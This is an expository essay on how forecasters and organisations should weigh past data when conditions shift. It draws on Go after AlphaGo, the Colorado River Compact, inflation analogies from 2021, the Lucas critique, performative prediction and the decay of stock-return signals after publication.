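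Another test of the idea is whether predictions based on causes hold up better in new conditions. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, compared models that used only causal inputs with models that used every available input, on 16 prediction tasks. The models with every input were more accurate on every task, in both familiar and new conditions. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when conditions changed.

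Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of these tasks in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal turned out to have the least stable links to the outcome. In the income task, for instance, the links with place of birth and race changed a lot. The links with many non-causal inputs barely changed, so leaving those inputs out discarded reliable information. In their simulation, the model with every input predicted better than the causal model when all links stayed the same, but worse when the non-causal links reversed.

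According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), even a well-chosen causal input can have an unstable link to the outcome when hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome change between environments. A non-causal input can then help by standing in for the missing cause. The paper proves that good predictions in this case require relationships specific to each environment as well as the constant ones.

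Two papers test changes over time, with mixed results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) tested its models under several kinds of shift, including training on patients admitted before 2014 and predicting outcomes for later ones. It reports that its model with all variables did even better than the version restricted to causal ones. *CAFE* (2026) used approximate causal structure to help construct inputs, without excluding everything else. Its model kept 91.4 to 95.2 per cent of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three tests, a rival method based on correlations did worse than using the raw data.

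These results are evidence against discarding everything except known causes. They don't show whether most mechanisms persist, and none of the tests compares strategic with tactical knowledge. Jenke and Gelpi found that the causes of conflict differed between eras, which suggests that broad relations can change too.

### When the openings changed and the local fights did not

In the board game Go, strategic knowledge aged worse than tactical knowledge. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The opening is largely strategic, because the players stake out areas that will matter much later. Tactical skill includes "reading" life and death, which means working out whether a surrounded group of stones can survive. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol.

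Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, moves that broke with all recorded sequences scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

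Copying doesn't fully explain the improvement, since moves that differed from the program's choice also improved. But the study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to have learned from the programs mainly at that stage. It therefore can't show whether tactical skill in later fights improved.

Correct answers to life-and-death problems, by contrast, didn't need revising, because they follow from the rules, which had not changed. If a group in a given position can't escape capture against the best play, that was equally true in 1950. But professionals don't read fights perfectly. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) found that they fell furthest behind the programs in the middle of the game, where most of the fighting takes place.

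Because the rules were constant, parts of the old opening theory must have been wrong from the start rather than outdated. Three generations of experts missed these errors, probably because feedback on openings is so poor. A professional game lasts about 216 moves on average, so many later mistakes can hide the effect of an early one, while a player who misreads a local fight often loses the stones within a few moves.

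Clausewitz described the same thing in war. Once a method succeeds, other nations copy it until it becomes fashionable, and it enters theory on the basis of general experience, without anyone having verified it. So a strategic belief can last for decades because nobody has tested it properly. The shipping company should be wary of a rule whose main support is that managers have always followed it.

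The way players learned from the programs also bears on what an archive should contain. The 2020 study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals found that they improved after open-source programs appeared in October 2017. AlphaGo's published games had shown only its moves, but the newer programs also showed how they rated each position and how they would answer other moves. Players had also had more time to adapt by then, which may partly explain why they improved. Still, the finding fits Clausewitz's advice that one thoroughly analysed example teaches more than ten superficial ones. If the archive records which routes the company chose but not which alternatives it rejected or why, managers will learn much less from it.

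### When the tactics change

The war in Ukraine shows the opposite pattern. Small drones steered by radio using live video became a major weapon there in 2023, and both sides responded with more jamming. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt, and by 2025 both armies were using them widely. Troops hung nets over supply roads to catch incoming drones.

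A unit that used the 2023 success rate of radio-controlled drones to estimate its chances in 2025 would have been badly wrong. Conditions had changed, partly because each side was trying to defeat the other's methods. In Go, by contrast, even an opponent who plays a surprising move can't change what counts as a capture.

Some tactical knowledge from 2023 still applied. Jamming still cut the link to radio-controlled drones, and a drone's battery still limited its flight. Some strategic knowledge also lasted. Both armies still needed to bring food and ammunition to the front and could gain by cutting the other's supply roads, though the methods for doing so had changed.

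How long a lesson lasts thus depends more on what it is based on than on whether it is tactical or strategic. A result that follows from fixed rules or physics can last indefinitely, even if it concerns a small detail. A lesson that depends on current equipment or rivals' current behavior, such as a choice of route that works only if a rival stays away, may expire within months.

### Principles that survive by ruling out little

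General principles may also last because they are too vague to be proved wrong. "Use your strength against the enemy's weakness" fits Rome's attack on Spain, but it would have fitted a direct attack on Hannibal just as well if that had succeeded. Clausewitz gave similar examples. Some writers considered the campaigns of the Austrian field marshal Daun models of prudence, and others thought them timid. Napoleon's defeat in 1812 could be put down to too much energy or too little, and a principle that recommends "the right amount of energy" is consistent with both explanations.

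A principle's survival is evidence for it only to the extent that the principle could have failed. If a worthless principle always picks one of two options, with an even chance of picking the better one, it has only about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row, so ten straight successes would be impressive. But a principle that permits both options can't be wrong, so its successes aren't evidence for it, however many there are.

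Greater precision usually makes a principle less durable. The shipping company could adopt any of three rules about debt:

- "Be prudent about borrowing" will never go out of date, but it doesn't tell the board whether to take a particular loan.
- "Keep debt below half the value of the fleet" rules out some loans. It could fail if ship prices become more volatile.
- "Keep debt below $40 million" is easier still to apply, but inflation or growth in the fleet will make it obsolete.

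A less durable rule can be more useful than a durable one if it settles more decisions and does little harm once it is outdated. Suppose the board faces ten decisions, each between two options, and tosses a coin whenever its rule gives no answer. A specific rule settles nine of the ten but has only a 40 per cent chance of still being valid. A general rule settles two and has a 95 per cent chance. If an outdated rule does no better than a coin toss, the specific rule leads to 6.8 good decisions on average and the general one to about 6, so the board should prefer the specific rule even though it is probably out of date. If an outdated rule always leads to the worse option, the specific rule yields only 4.1 good decisions on average and the general one 5.9, so the board should prefer the general rule.

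The company can check whether a principle has both content and lasting value by applying it blind to later cases:

1. Write down the principle and the conditions under which it applies, using only cases before a chosen date.
2. Ask somebody else to collect later decisions and list the options that the decision-makers seriously considered, leaving out what they chose and what happened.
3. Have several people apply the principle separately. If they pick different options, or say that it permits all of them, it has little content.
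4. Reveal the outcomes and compare the principle's success rate with that of a simple alternative, such as continuing the existing plan.
5. Repeat the test with cases from successively later periods. A falling success rate suggests that the principle is expiring.

The advice "use strength against weakness" would probably fail at step 3 when applied to an invasion. The advice "if an invading army is too strong to defeat at home, attack the territory that supplies it" would pass that step, because it favours an attack abroad over a battle at home or a negotiated peace, but it might then fail at step 4.

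The check works better with obscure cases, because people may recognize a famous one and remember how it ended. Even then, the company can't observe what would have happened under the options nobody chose. It can compare decisions that followed the principle with similar ones that didn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

The number of cases is also a limit. If a principle picks the better of two options in 7 of 10 cases, chance alone would produce a result at least that good 17 per cent of the time. With 21 of 30, the figure is 2 per cent. The company could collect thirty route decisions from its own archive and those of other shipping lines, but it can't get thirty independent tests of a debt rule from four slumps.

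## Which past cases should count towards a forecast?

The shipping company's board has only four slumps of its own to learn from. It could also count slumps at other shipping lines, or in other industries that buy expensive equipment on credit. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one, and an outcome's base rate is how often it occurred within that class.

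Suppose one of the company's four slumps lasted more than two years, as did 12 of 30 slumps across all kinds of shipping. The base rate of a long slump is then 25 per cent for the company and 40 per cent for all shipping. The company's own slumps are more similar to its next one, but a different outcome in one of them would have doubled the base rate or cut it to zero. The rate for all shipping is steadier, but it includes oil tankers and grain ships, whose markets may work differently. The forecaster faces the same trade-off between bias and variance as in choosing a window, but has to choose kinds of case as well as years.

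Widening the reference class can change a base rate about tenfold. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of which countries would openly declare nuclear weapons in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They asked about 21 candidates in 1988 and 21 in 1997, mostly countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one or could plausibly start one. Within 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions, or 12 per cent. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries both times, the base rate would have been just over 1 per cent. That would have been far too low for Pakistan, though 12 per cent is far too high for Iceland.

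### How the start date changes a base rate

Suppose an event has occurred twice in the past 200 years, both times before 1950, and a forecaster wants the chance that it will occur next year. Dividing events by years gives 1 per cent for the full record and zero for the years since 1950, although a quiet record doesn't make an event impossible. Laplace's rule, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids a forecast of zero:

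$$P(\text{event next year})=\frac{\text{events}+1}{\text{years}+2}$$

| Years counted | Events | Plain frequency | Laplace's rule, next year | Laplace's rule, next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 76 (since 1950) | 0 | 0% | 1.3% | 25% |
| 36 (since 1990) | 0 | 0% | 2.6% | 40% |

The last column shows the result of updating the rule after each further quiet year. With 36 quiet years on record, the chance that next year is quiet too is 37/38. If it is, the chance for the year after is 38/39, and so on. Multiplying the first 25 of these fractions gives 37/62, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one event.

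The shortest window gives the highest figure even though it contains no events. The rule starts with every yearly probability from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. For the 36-year window, this gives one event in 38 years, or 2.6 per cent. The figure is higher because 36 quiet years are weaker evidence of safety than 76, not because the danger has grown since 1990.

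An initial guess of 50 per cent a year makes little sense for an event as rare as a great war. If similar events elsewhere have occurred about once a century, the forecaster could add one imaginary event in 100 imaginary years to the real record. The estimates become 1.0 per cent for the 200-year record, 0.6 per cent since 1950 and 0.7 per cent since 1990, so the longest window now gives the highest figure. With so few real events, the estimate depends as much on the initial guess as on the start date.

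The forecaster also needs a reason for the start date other than the lack of events after it, as with the postwar record of wars. A new treaty or technology that removed a cause of the event would be a good reason. In this example, though, the start date hardly matters, since 200 years of data give an estimate of 1.5 per cent and 76 years give 1.3 per cent.

### A river divided after wet years

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 based permanent water rights on a short and unusually wet record of the river's flow. It divided the river between an Upper Basin of four states and a Lower Basin of three. According to Eos, an earth-science magazine, the negotiators assumed that an average of 16.4 million acre-feet a year flowed past Lee Ferry, the dividing point in northern Arizona. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. The compact gave each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and a 1944 treaty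 promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which brought the total to 16.5 million, slightly more than the assumed flow.

The gauge at Lee Ferry had opened only in summer 1921, so government engineers had used measurements from a dam about 620 miles downstream. They subtracted the flow of one large tributary and assumed that the other tributaries added as much water along the way as evaporation removed. Eugene La Rue, a federal hydrologist, used gauges upstream of Lee Ferry and estimated 15.0 million for 1895 to 1920. For the years before anyone measured the river, he inferred its flow from the level of Utah's Great Salt Lake.

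La Rue wrote to Herbert Hoover, who chaired the negotiations, and received only a thank-you note. The higher estimate gave every state more water to claim, which made agreement easier. So a poor method and wishful thinking, as well as a short record, contributed to the error.

Tree rings later showed that the early 1900s had been unusually wet. Trees in the basin grow wider rings in wet years, so researchers can compare ring widths with gauge readings for recent decades and use older wood to estimate earlier flows. TreeFlow's *Pioneering work in the Colorado River basin (1940s)* describes an early tree-ring index in which the first two decades of the 1900s appear to be the longest period of sustained above-average flow since at least the early 1600s.

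A fuller reconstruction in 1976 indicated that 1905 to 1930 was the wettest period of its length in 400 years, according to TreeFlow's *The first reconstruction of streamflow for Lees Ferry (1976)*. Woodhouse, Gray and Meko (2006), in *Updated streamflow reconstructions for the Upper Colorado River Basin*, estimated a higher long-term average than earlier reconstructions had, but confirmed that the allocations were based on one of the wettest periods in five centuries. *Medieval drought in the upper Colorado River Basin* (2007) extended the record back to 762 and found a drought in the mid-1100s that reduced average flow by more than 15 per cent over 25 years.

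The table compares estimates of the average flow at Lee Ferry. The 13.5 million figure comes from a National Academies Press report, and the two long modern averages come from the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026). The figure for 2025 comes from *Colorado River Basin Storage Continues Slide Toward System Crash* (Castle, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). The modern figures are "natural" flows, which add back the water that people took out upstream.

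| Period or source | Flow, million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Total promised by 1944 | 16.5 |
| Assumed in the 1922 negotiations | 16.4 |
| La Rue, 1895–1920 | 15.0 |
| Tree rings, from 1512 (1970s estimate) | 13.5 |
| Tree rings, 1573–1595 | 11.2 |
| Modern record, 1906–2024 | 14.6 |
| Modern record, 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| 2025 alone | 8.5 |

Even the longest record available is a poor guide for the negotiators' successors, because the flow has fallen since 2000. Gangopadhyay (2022) reports that the average flow over the latest 22 years had dropped below the lowest 22-year average in the reconstruction from 762 to 2005. He also cites an estimate that higher temperatures caused about a third of the decline between 2000 and 2017. Rain and snowfall may recover, but the part of the decline caused by warming probably won't reverse.

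Planners can take the size of natural droughts from the old record and the effect of warming from recent data. The modern averages imply that the flow was about 15.2 million before 2000 and has fallen by 2.8 million since then. If warming accounts for a third of that fall, a return to the rain and snow of the 20th century would bring the flow back to only about 14.3 million. A drought like the one in the 1100s would then reduce the average to about 12.2 million, less than three quarters of the amount promised. This calculation is rough, and further warming would lower the figures.

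The choice of period still affects official forecasts. The federal forecasters' "minimum probable" inflow is a level the river should exceed in nine years out of ten. But according to Castle and colleagues, in five of the previous ten years the river carried less water than the minimum forecast for 2027. They attribute this to the forecasters' 30-year reference period, 1991 to 2020, which doesn't fully reflect how dry the past decade has been.

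The compact also made the error harder to adjust to because it allotted fixed amounts. If 12.4 million acre-feet pass Lee Ferry and 7.5 million belong to the Lower Basin, only 4.9 million remain for the Upper Basin, before it contributes anything to Mexico's share. When the Upper Basin states divided their water in 1948, they didn't know how much would be left, so most of them agreed on percentages. Dividing water by percentage doesn't require a correct forecast, because each state's share falls with the flow.

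Several of the rules for operating the Colorado River's reservoirs expire in 2026. After a winter with record-low snowpack, combined storage in the two largest, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, is lower than at any time since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The federal government had sought agreement on new long-term rules since 2022 but did not get it. In August 2026, the Department of the Interior adopted a framework for 2027–2036 but set operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028 (Bureau of Reclamation, *Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The framework fixes principles and permitted ranges for the decade, and the department expects to issue new guidelines every two years unless the parties agree on a longer period. The guidelines cover only two years partly because negotiations failed, but the short period also lets managers revise the rules as the river changes.

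### Which inflation did 2021 resemble?

A forecaster can also compare the present with a single past case, a reference class of one. American consumer prices rose 5.4 per cent in the year to June 2021 (the blog Conversable Economist, 2021), and policymakers wanted to know whether inflation would fade. Some economists saw parallels with the late 1960s and 1970s, although DT Next's *Recovery Patterns* (2021) noted important differences. Jerome Powell, the central bank's chair, did not expect a repeat of the 1970s because the bank was committed to stable prices, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Recent Inflation Is No Reason to Pare Back Needed Investments*.

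*Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, by the White House economists Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi (2021), made a more systematic comparison. It examined the six periods since the Second World War in which annual inflation had reached 5 per cent or more.

| Period | Length in months | Main cause | Main difference from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1946–October 1948 | 28 | Shortages, pent-up demand, end of price controls | No price controls in the pandemic |
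| December 1950–December 1951 | 13 | Korean War, rush to buy goods | Households weren't hoarding |
| March 1969–January 1971 | 23 | Long economic boom | No such boom |
| April 1973–October 1982 | 115 | Two rises in oil prices | Oil not the main cause |
| April 1989–May 1991 | 26 | Oil, first Gulf War | Oil not the main cause |
| July–August 2008 | 2 | Oil | Oil not the main cause |

Rouse and colleagues judged the late 1940s the closest match to the inflation of 2021. In both periods, a national emergency had disrupted the production of durable goods such as cars, and households had saved money that they then rushed to spend. Inflation exceeded 20 per cent in 1947 but fell after about two years, as supply recovered and demand levelled off. They concluded that the 2021 inflation could also decline quickly once supply chains recovered, though they warned that no single episode was a perfect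 template.

Their list began in 1946 because comparable price data did not go back further. Three months before the list was published, the White House's *Pandemic Prices* (2021) had also mentioned a short burst of inflation in 1918, when an influenza pandemic coincided with the end of a war. That case may have been at least as relevant, but the list left it out for lack of comparable data, not because its causes were different.

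Inflation kept rising to 9.1 per cent in June 2022, then fell to about 3 per cent a year later. It stayed at or above 5 per cent for just under two years. The late 1940s were a better guide to how long high inflation would last than the years from 1973 to 1982, but the decline began later than many readers would have expected from the word "quickly". The outcome doesn't prove the White House economists had identified the right causes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 per cent while supply chains were recovering. The recovery, the higher rates or both could have brought inflation down.

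A base rate would have done about as well as the chosen analogy. The median length of the six episodes was just over two years. One of the six lasted almost ten years, so a forecaster could have put the chance of a very long episode at about 17 per cent, or 25 per cent by Laplace's rule. One correct result, based on only six episodes, doesn't show that the median is generally the better method. But the base rate would have provided a likely duration and the probability of a much longer episode, and Rouse and colleagues gave neither.

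Rudd, a Federal Reserve economist, was more sceptical about such comparisons. He studied one of the inflation episodes that economists often used as an analogy and found few usable lessons, other than that monetary policy is hard to make.

### Listing likenesses and differences

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a way to examine an analogy before acting on it. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes the method from their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Its main steps are:

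1. List what is known, what is unclear and what people merely presume about the present situation.
2. For each analogy, list its likenesses to the present and its differences. May advised further discussion unless there were at least three of each.
3. Trace the history of the issue itself as far back as practicable, including when it began and who was involved.
4. Put odds on the expected outcomes.
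5. Ask "Alexander's question": what new evidence would change a current presumption?

In July 2021, decision-makers knew that inflation was high and goods were scarce, but not how long the shortages would last. Many presumed that people would not come to expect years of high inflation and raise prices and wages in response. Rouse and colleagues in effect answered Alexander's question by saying that a rise in long-run inflation expectations to historically high levels would be a warning sign. They could also have set a date by which inflation should fall if the comparison with the 1940s was right.

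Neustadt and May's main example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers examined several analogies and dropped the less helpful ones, such as the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. But they took seriously the comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and this comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike.

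American health officials had the 1918 influenza pandemic much in mind when they began a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. The pandemic they expected did not occur, as Krause (2006) recounts in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. If they had also compared 1976 with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, they would have had a wider range of possible outcomes to consider. The campaign may still have been reasonable, since vaccinating people against a pandemic that never arrives does much less harm than being unprepared for one like 1918.

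Sometimes the most useful history is the history of the issue itself. In a case described in The New York Review of Books, President Carter's administration learned in 1979 of a Soviet military unit in Cuba and assumed it was a new provocation. Nobody asked when the unit had arrived. The dispute delayed an arms treaty in the Senate. The treaty lost support there, and Carter withdrew it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

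The evidence for Neustadt and May's method consists mainly of cases like these, which they chose knowing how each had ended, so it doesn't show how often the method leads to a bad decision. The lists also don't show which differences matter. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses the comparison between the war in Ukraine and Germany's threat to Czechoslovakia in 1938. Unlike Nazi Germany, Russia has nuclear weapons, and that difference alone could outweigh many similarities. A causal diagram of the kind Pearl and Bareinboim use can help, because drawing one requires the forecaster to state how each difference would affect the outcome.

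### How accurate are forecasts 25 years ahead?

Few old long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found many too vague to judge, and others hard to check because the data were private, unreliable or lost.

The study by Tetlock and colleagues is a rare exception because its forecasters gave numerical probabilities for clearly defined events. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each candidate country would declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other forecasters.

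They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The table also shows the score from forecasting the same base rate for every case. That benchmark had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequencies, which nobody knew in advance.

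| Subject and horizon | Same base rate for all | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was half that of the base rate even at 25 years. They were good at judging which countries were more likely to acquire them. Their average 25-year forecasts were 71 per cent for Pakistan and 72 per cent for North Korea, both of which later declared nuclear weapons, and 5 per cent for Japan, which did not. They gave Iran 52 per cent, and it had not declared any by 2022. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, and at 25 years both groups only slightly outperformed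 the base rate.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, scores forecasters by the chance that they gave a higher forecast to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Nuclear specialists scored 0.98 for forecasts 5 years ahead and 0.97 for 25 years ahead. For border changes, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the scores differ because nuclear proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, but borders change for many unrelated reasons.

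The researchers deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, so these results don't show that experts can usually forecast 25 years ahead. In Tetlock's earlier work, experts had trouble beating simple base rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions even one to five years ahead. The nuclear result also depends on just three countries that declared weapons. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also declared weapons, the specialists' lead shrank but remained.

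A forecaster also has to extend a short-range estimate over a longer period. If the yearly chance $f$ stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one event in $T$ years is

$$P=1-(1-f)^T$$

At that steady rate, a 10 per cent chance in five years becomes 41 per cent in 25. Most people whose five-year forecasts were at least 10 per cent raised them by less than the formula requires. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they stayed too close to their first estimates. But a smaller increase can be correct when the forecaster is unsure of the yearly rate, because each quiet year is a reason to lower it. In the example with 36 quiet years, compounding 2.6 per cent gives 49 per cent over 25 years, whereas updating the rate each year with Laplace's rule gives 40 per cent.

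Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, especially at 25 years, probably because individual errors cancelled out. A board can do this easily by collecting separate estimates before its members discuss them.

Base rates help least when an event has never happened under present conditions. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, which nobody had done since 1945. The specialists gave 11 per cent on average and the others 18 per cent, while Laplace's rule, applied to the 52 years since 1945, gives 32 per cent. Nobody used one, so the lowest forecast scored best. But that was the most likely outcome even if the true risk was 32 per cent, so this one result can't show which estimate was closest to the true risk.

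## What happens when others respond to the decision?

Most of the changes described so far, such as steady drift in freight rates, would have happened whatever the learner did. But a decision can itself cause a distribution shift, because customers, rivals and voters respond to it. The record then shows only how people behaved before the decision, so more data of the same kind won't show how they will behave after it.

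Suppose the shipping company's records show that bookings rose by 20 per cent whenever it cut prices in the last week before a sailing. It did this only occasionally, so customers couldn't count on a discount. The 20 per cent figure accurately measures their response to an unexpected discount, but if the company makes the discount a standing rule, customers will learn to wait for it and stop booking early at full price.

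### The Lucas critique

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) made the same objection to the models economists used to compare government policies. The equations in these models describe how households and firms behaved in the past. But people base their behavior partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy will change the equations. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The main economic models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. In 1964, American unemployment was about 5 per cent and inflation was 1.3 per cent. In 1970, after several years of rising inflation, unemployment was almost the same, but inflation was nearly 6 per cent. The first large rise in oil prices came three years later,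 so it can't explain the higher inflation.

In Lucas's explanation, a seller who sees the price of their own goods rise can't tell at once whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. Suppose output rises by 0.5 per cent for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what sellers expected. While sellers expect 2 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal in any year with 4 per cent inflation, and a statistician will find a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then aims for 4 per cent every year, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4 per cent. Another fifty years of data from before the policy would have made the estimate of the trade-off more precise, but the trade-off would still have disappeared once sellers expected the higher inflation.

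Longer records give mixed support to the Lucas critique. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found large shifts in the equations for wages when the behavior of inflation changed, mainly in 1914, when countries left the gold standard, and in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change substantially. The critique is therefore a reason to expect that a pattern may change, but not a way to predict how much or how soon.

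Lucas accepted that the same models could forecast well in the short term. Forecasters already ignored most data from before 1947 and adjusted their equations whenever recent errors all went in the same direction, much as an adaptive window does. But a window that closely follows the current regime contains no evidence about how people would act under a different rule.

Lucas thought that older data could help if they covered periods with different rules that people understood at the time. An analyst could then estimate how behavior varies with the rule. The differences can be large. Earlier estimates of how much an investment tax credit would increase investment assumed that companies expected any change to be permanent. In Lucas's simplified model, a credit that usually lasts one year and then disappears for five has about 4.5 times the effect implied by that assumption, because companies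 hurry to use it.

Standing policies are especially exposed to others' responses. A price that lasts one day gives customers little time to adapt, whereas a published rule gives people years. Tactics also provoke a response when they are used repeatedly, as radio-controlled drones did in Ukraine.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can change behavior too. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

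Suppose the shipping company publishes a forecast $\theta$ of next month's freight rate, in hundreds of dollars. Customers who see a high forecast rush to book, which raises the rate, so the actual rate averages $10+\varepsilon\theta$. Each month the company retrains by using the latest average as its next forecast:

$$\theta_{t+1}=10+\varepsilon\theta_t$$

If $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the company first forecasts zero, the rate averages 10. The company then forecasts 10, and the rate averages 15. Its next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20, where the forecast is correct because $10+0.5\times20=20$. If $\varepsilon=1.2$, the forecasts after zero are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing because each increase is 20 per cent larger than the one before.

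In this example, retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition. They define $\varepsilon$ as the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Retraining converges to a single point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which scores the errors, and $\beta$ limits how fast the function's slope can change as the parameters or data change. For the squared error of a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

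A company that looked only at the rates of 10, 15 and 17.5 could easily mistake its own influence for drift. If it had also kept its forecasts, it would know that a forecast of 0 led to a rate of 10 and a forecast of 10 led to 15. If the relationship is linear and there is little noise, the company could calculate from those two months that $\varepsilon=0.5$ and go directly to a forecast of 20. An archive should therefore include past predictions and decisions as well as outcomes.

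Data from earlier forecasts can also make retraining more stable. Suppose the company forecasts how many ships will wait outside a port. Captains avoid the port when the forecast is high, so the number waiting is $10-\theta$. If the company uses only the latest figure, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 10 forever. If it averages the latest two figures, its forecasts go 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6 and settle at 5. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that using data from earlier rounds of retraining can make the process converge in a broader class of problems. But in the freight example with $\varepsilon=1.2$, averaging slows the rise and can't stop it.

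### A stable prediction may not be the best one

A prediction is stable if retraining on the outcomes it produces gives the same prediction. The best prediction has the smallest error on the outcomes it produces. In the freight example both are 20, because the forecast changes the average rate but not the noise around it. The two predictions can differ when a forecast also changes how predictable the outcome is.

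Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a forecast can match the outcome it produces without having the lowest expected error. The same numbers can describe a group of customers who would turn up with their cargo 70 per cent of the time if the company forecast 50 per cent. The company treats them better when its forecast is higher, so each point added to the forecast raises the true rate by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because the true rate is then also 75 per cent, and its expected squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent is too high, since only 77 per cent turn up, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183, because it makes the customers more predictable.

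Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best predictions are close together when the loss function is well behaved and predictions have little effect on outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the effects are stronger, retraining can converge on the prediction with the largest error. "Best" here means only the most accurate. A bank could predict defaults very accurately by charging some borrowers so much that they were bound to default, but this would be bad for both the bank and the borrowers.

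### Trading signals after publication

Financial markets provide many cases in which other people learned about a pattern and could act on it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 signals that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For each signal, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

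Dividing each signal's history into three periods separated luck from traders' response. If researchers found a signal partly by chance, its returns should fall as soon as their original data end. If traders learn about it from the published paper, its returns should fall again after publication.

| Period | Average length in months | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|---|
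| Original study's data | 323 | 0.58% | – |
| After those data, before publication | 56 | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.26% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each signal's returns with its earlier ones, so they differ slightly from those in the raw averages. Luck explains at most the first 26 per cent, because some traders probably saw drafts before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a minimum estimate of the effect of traders who learned about the signals. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and returns stayed higher where the shares were expensive to trade. An investor who averaged the returns from all three periods, weighted by length, would expect 0.47 per cent a month, almost 80 per cent more than the return after publication.

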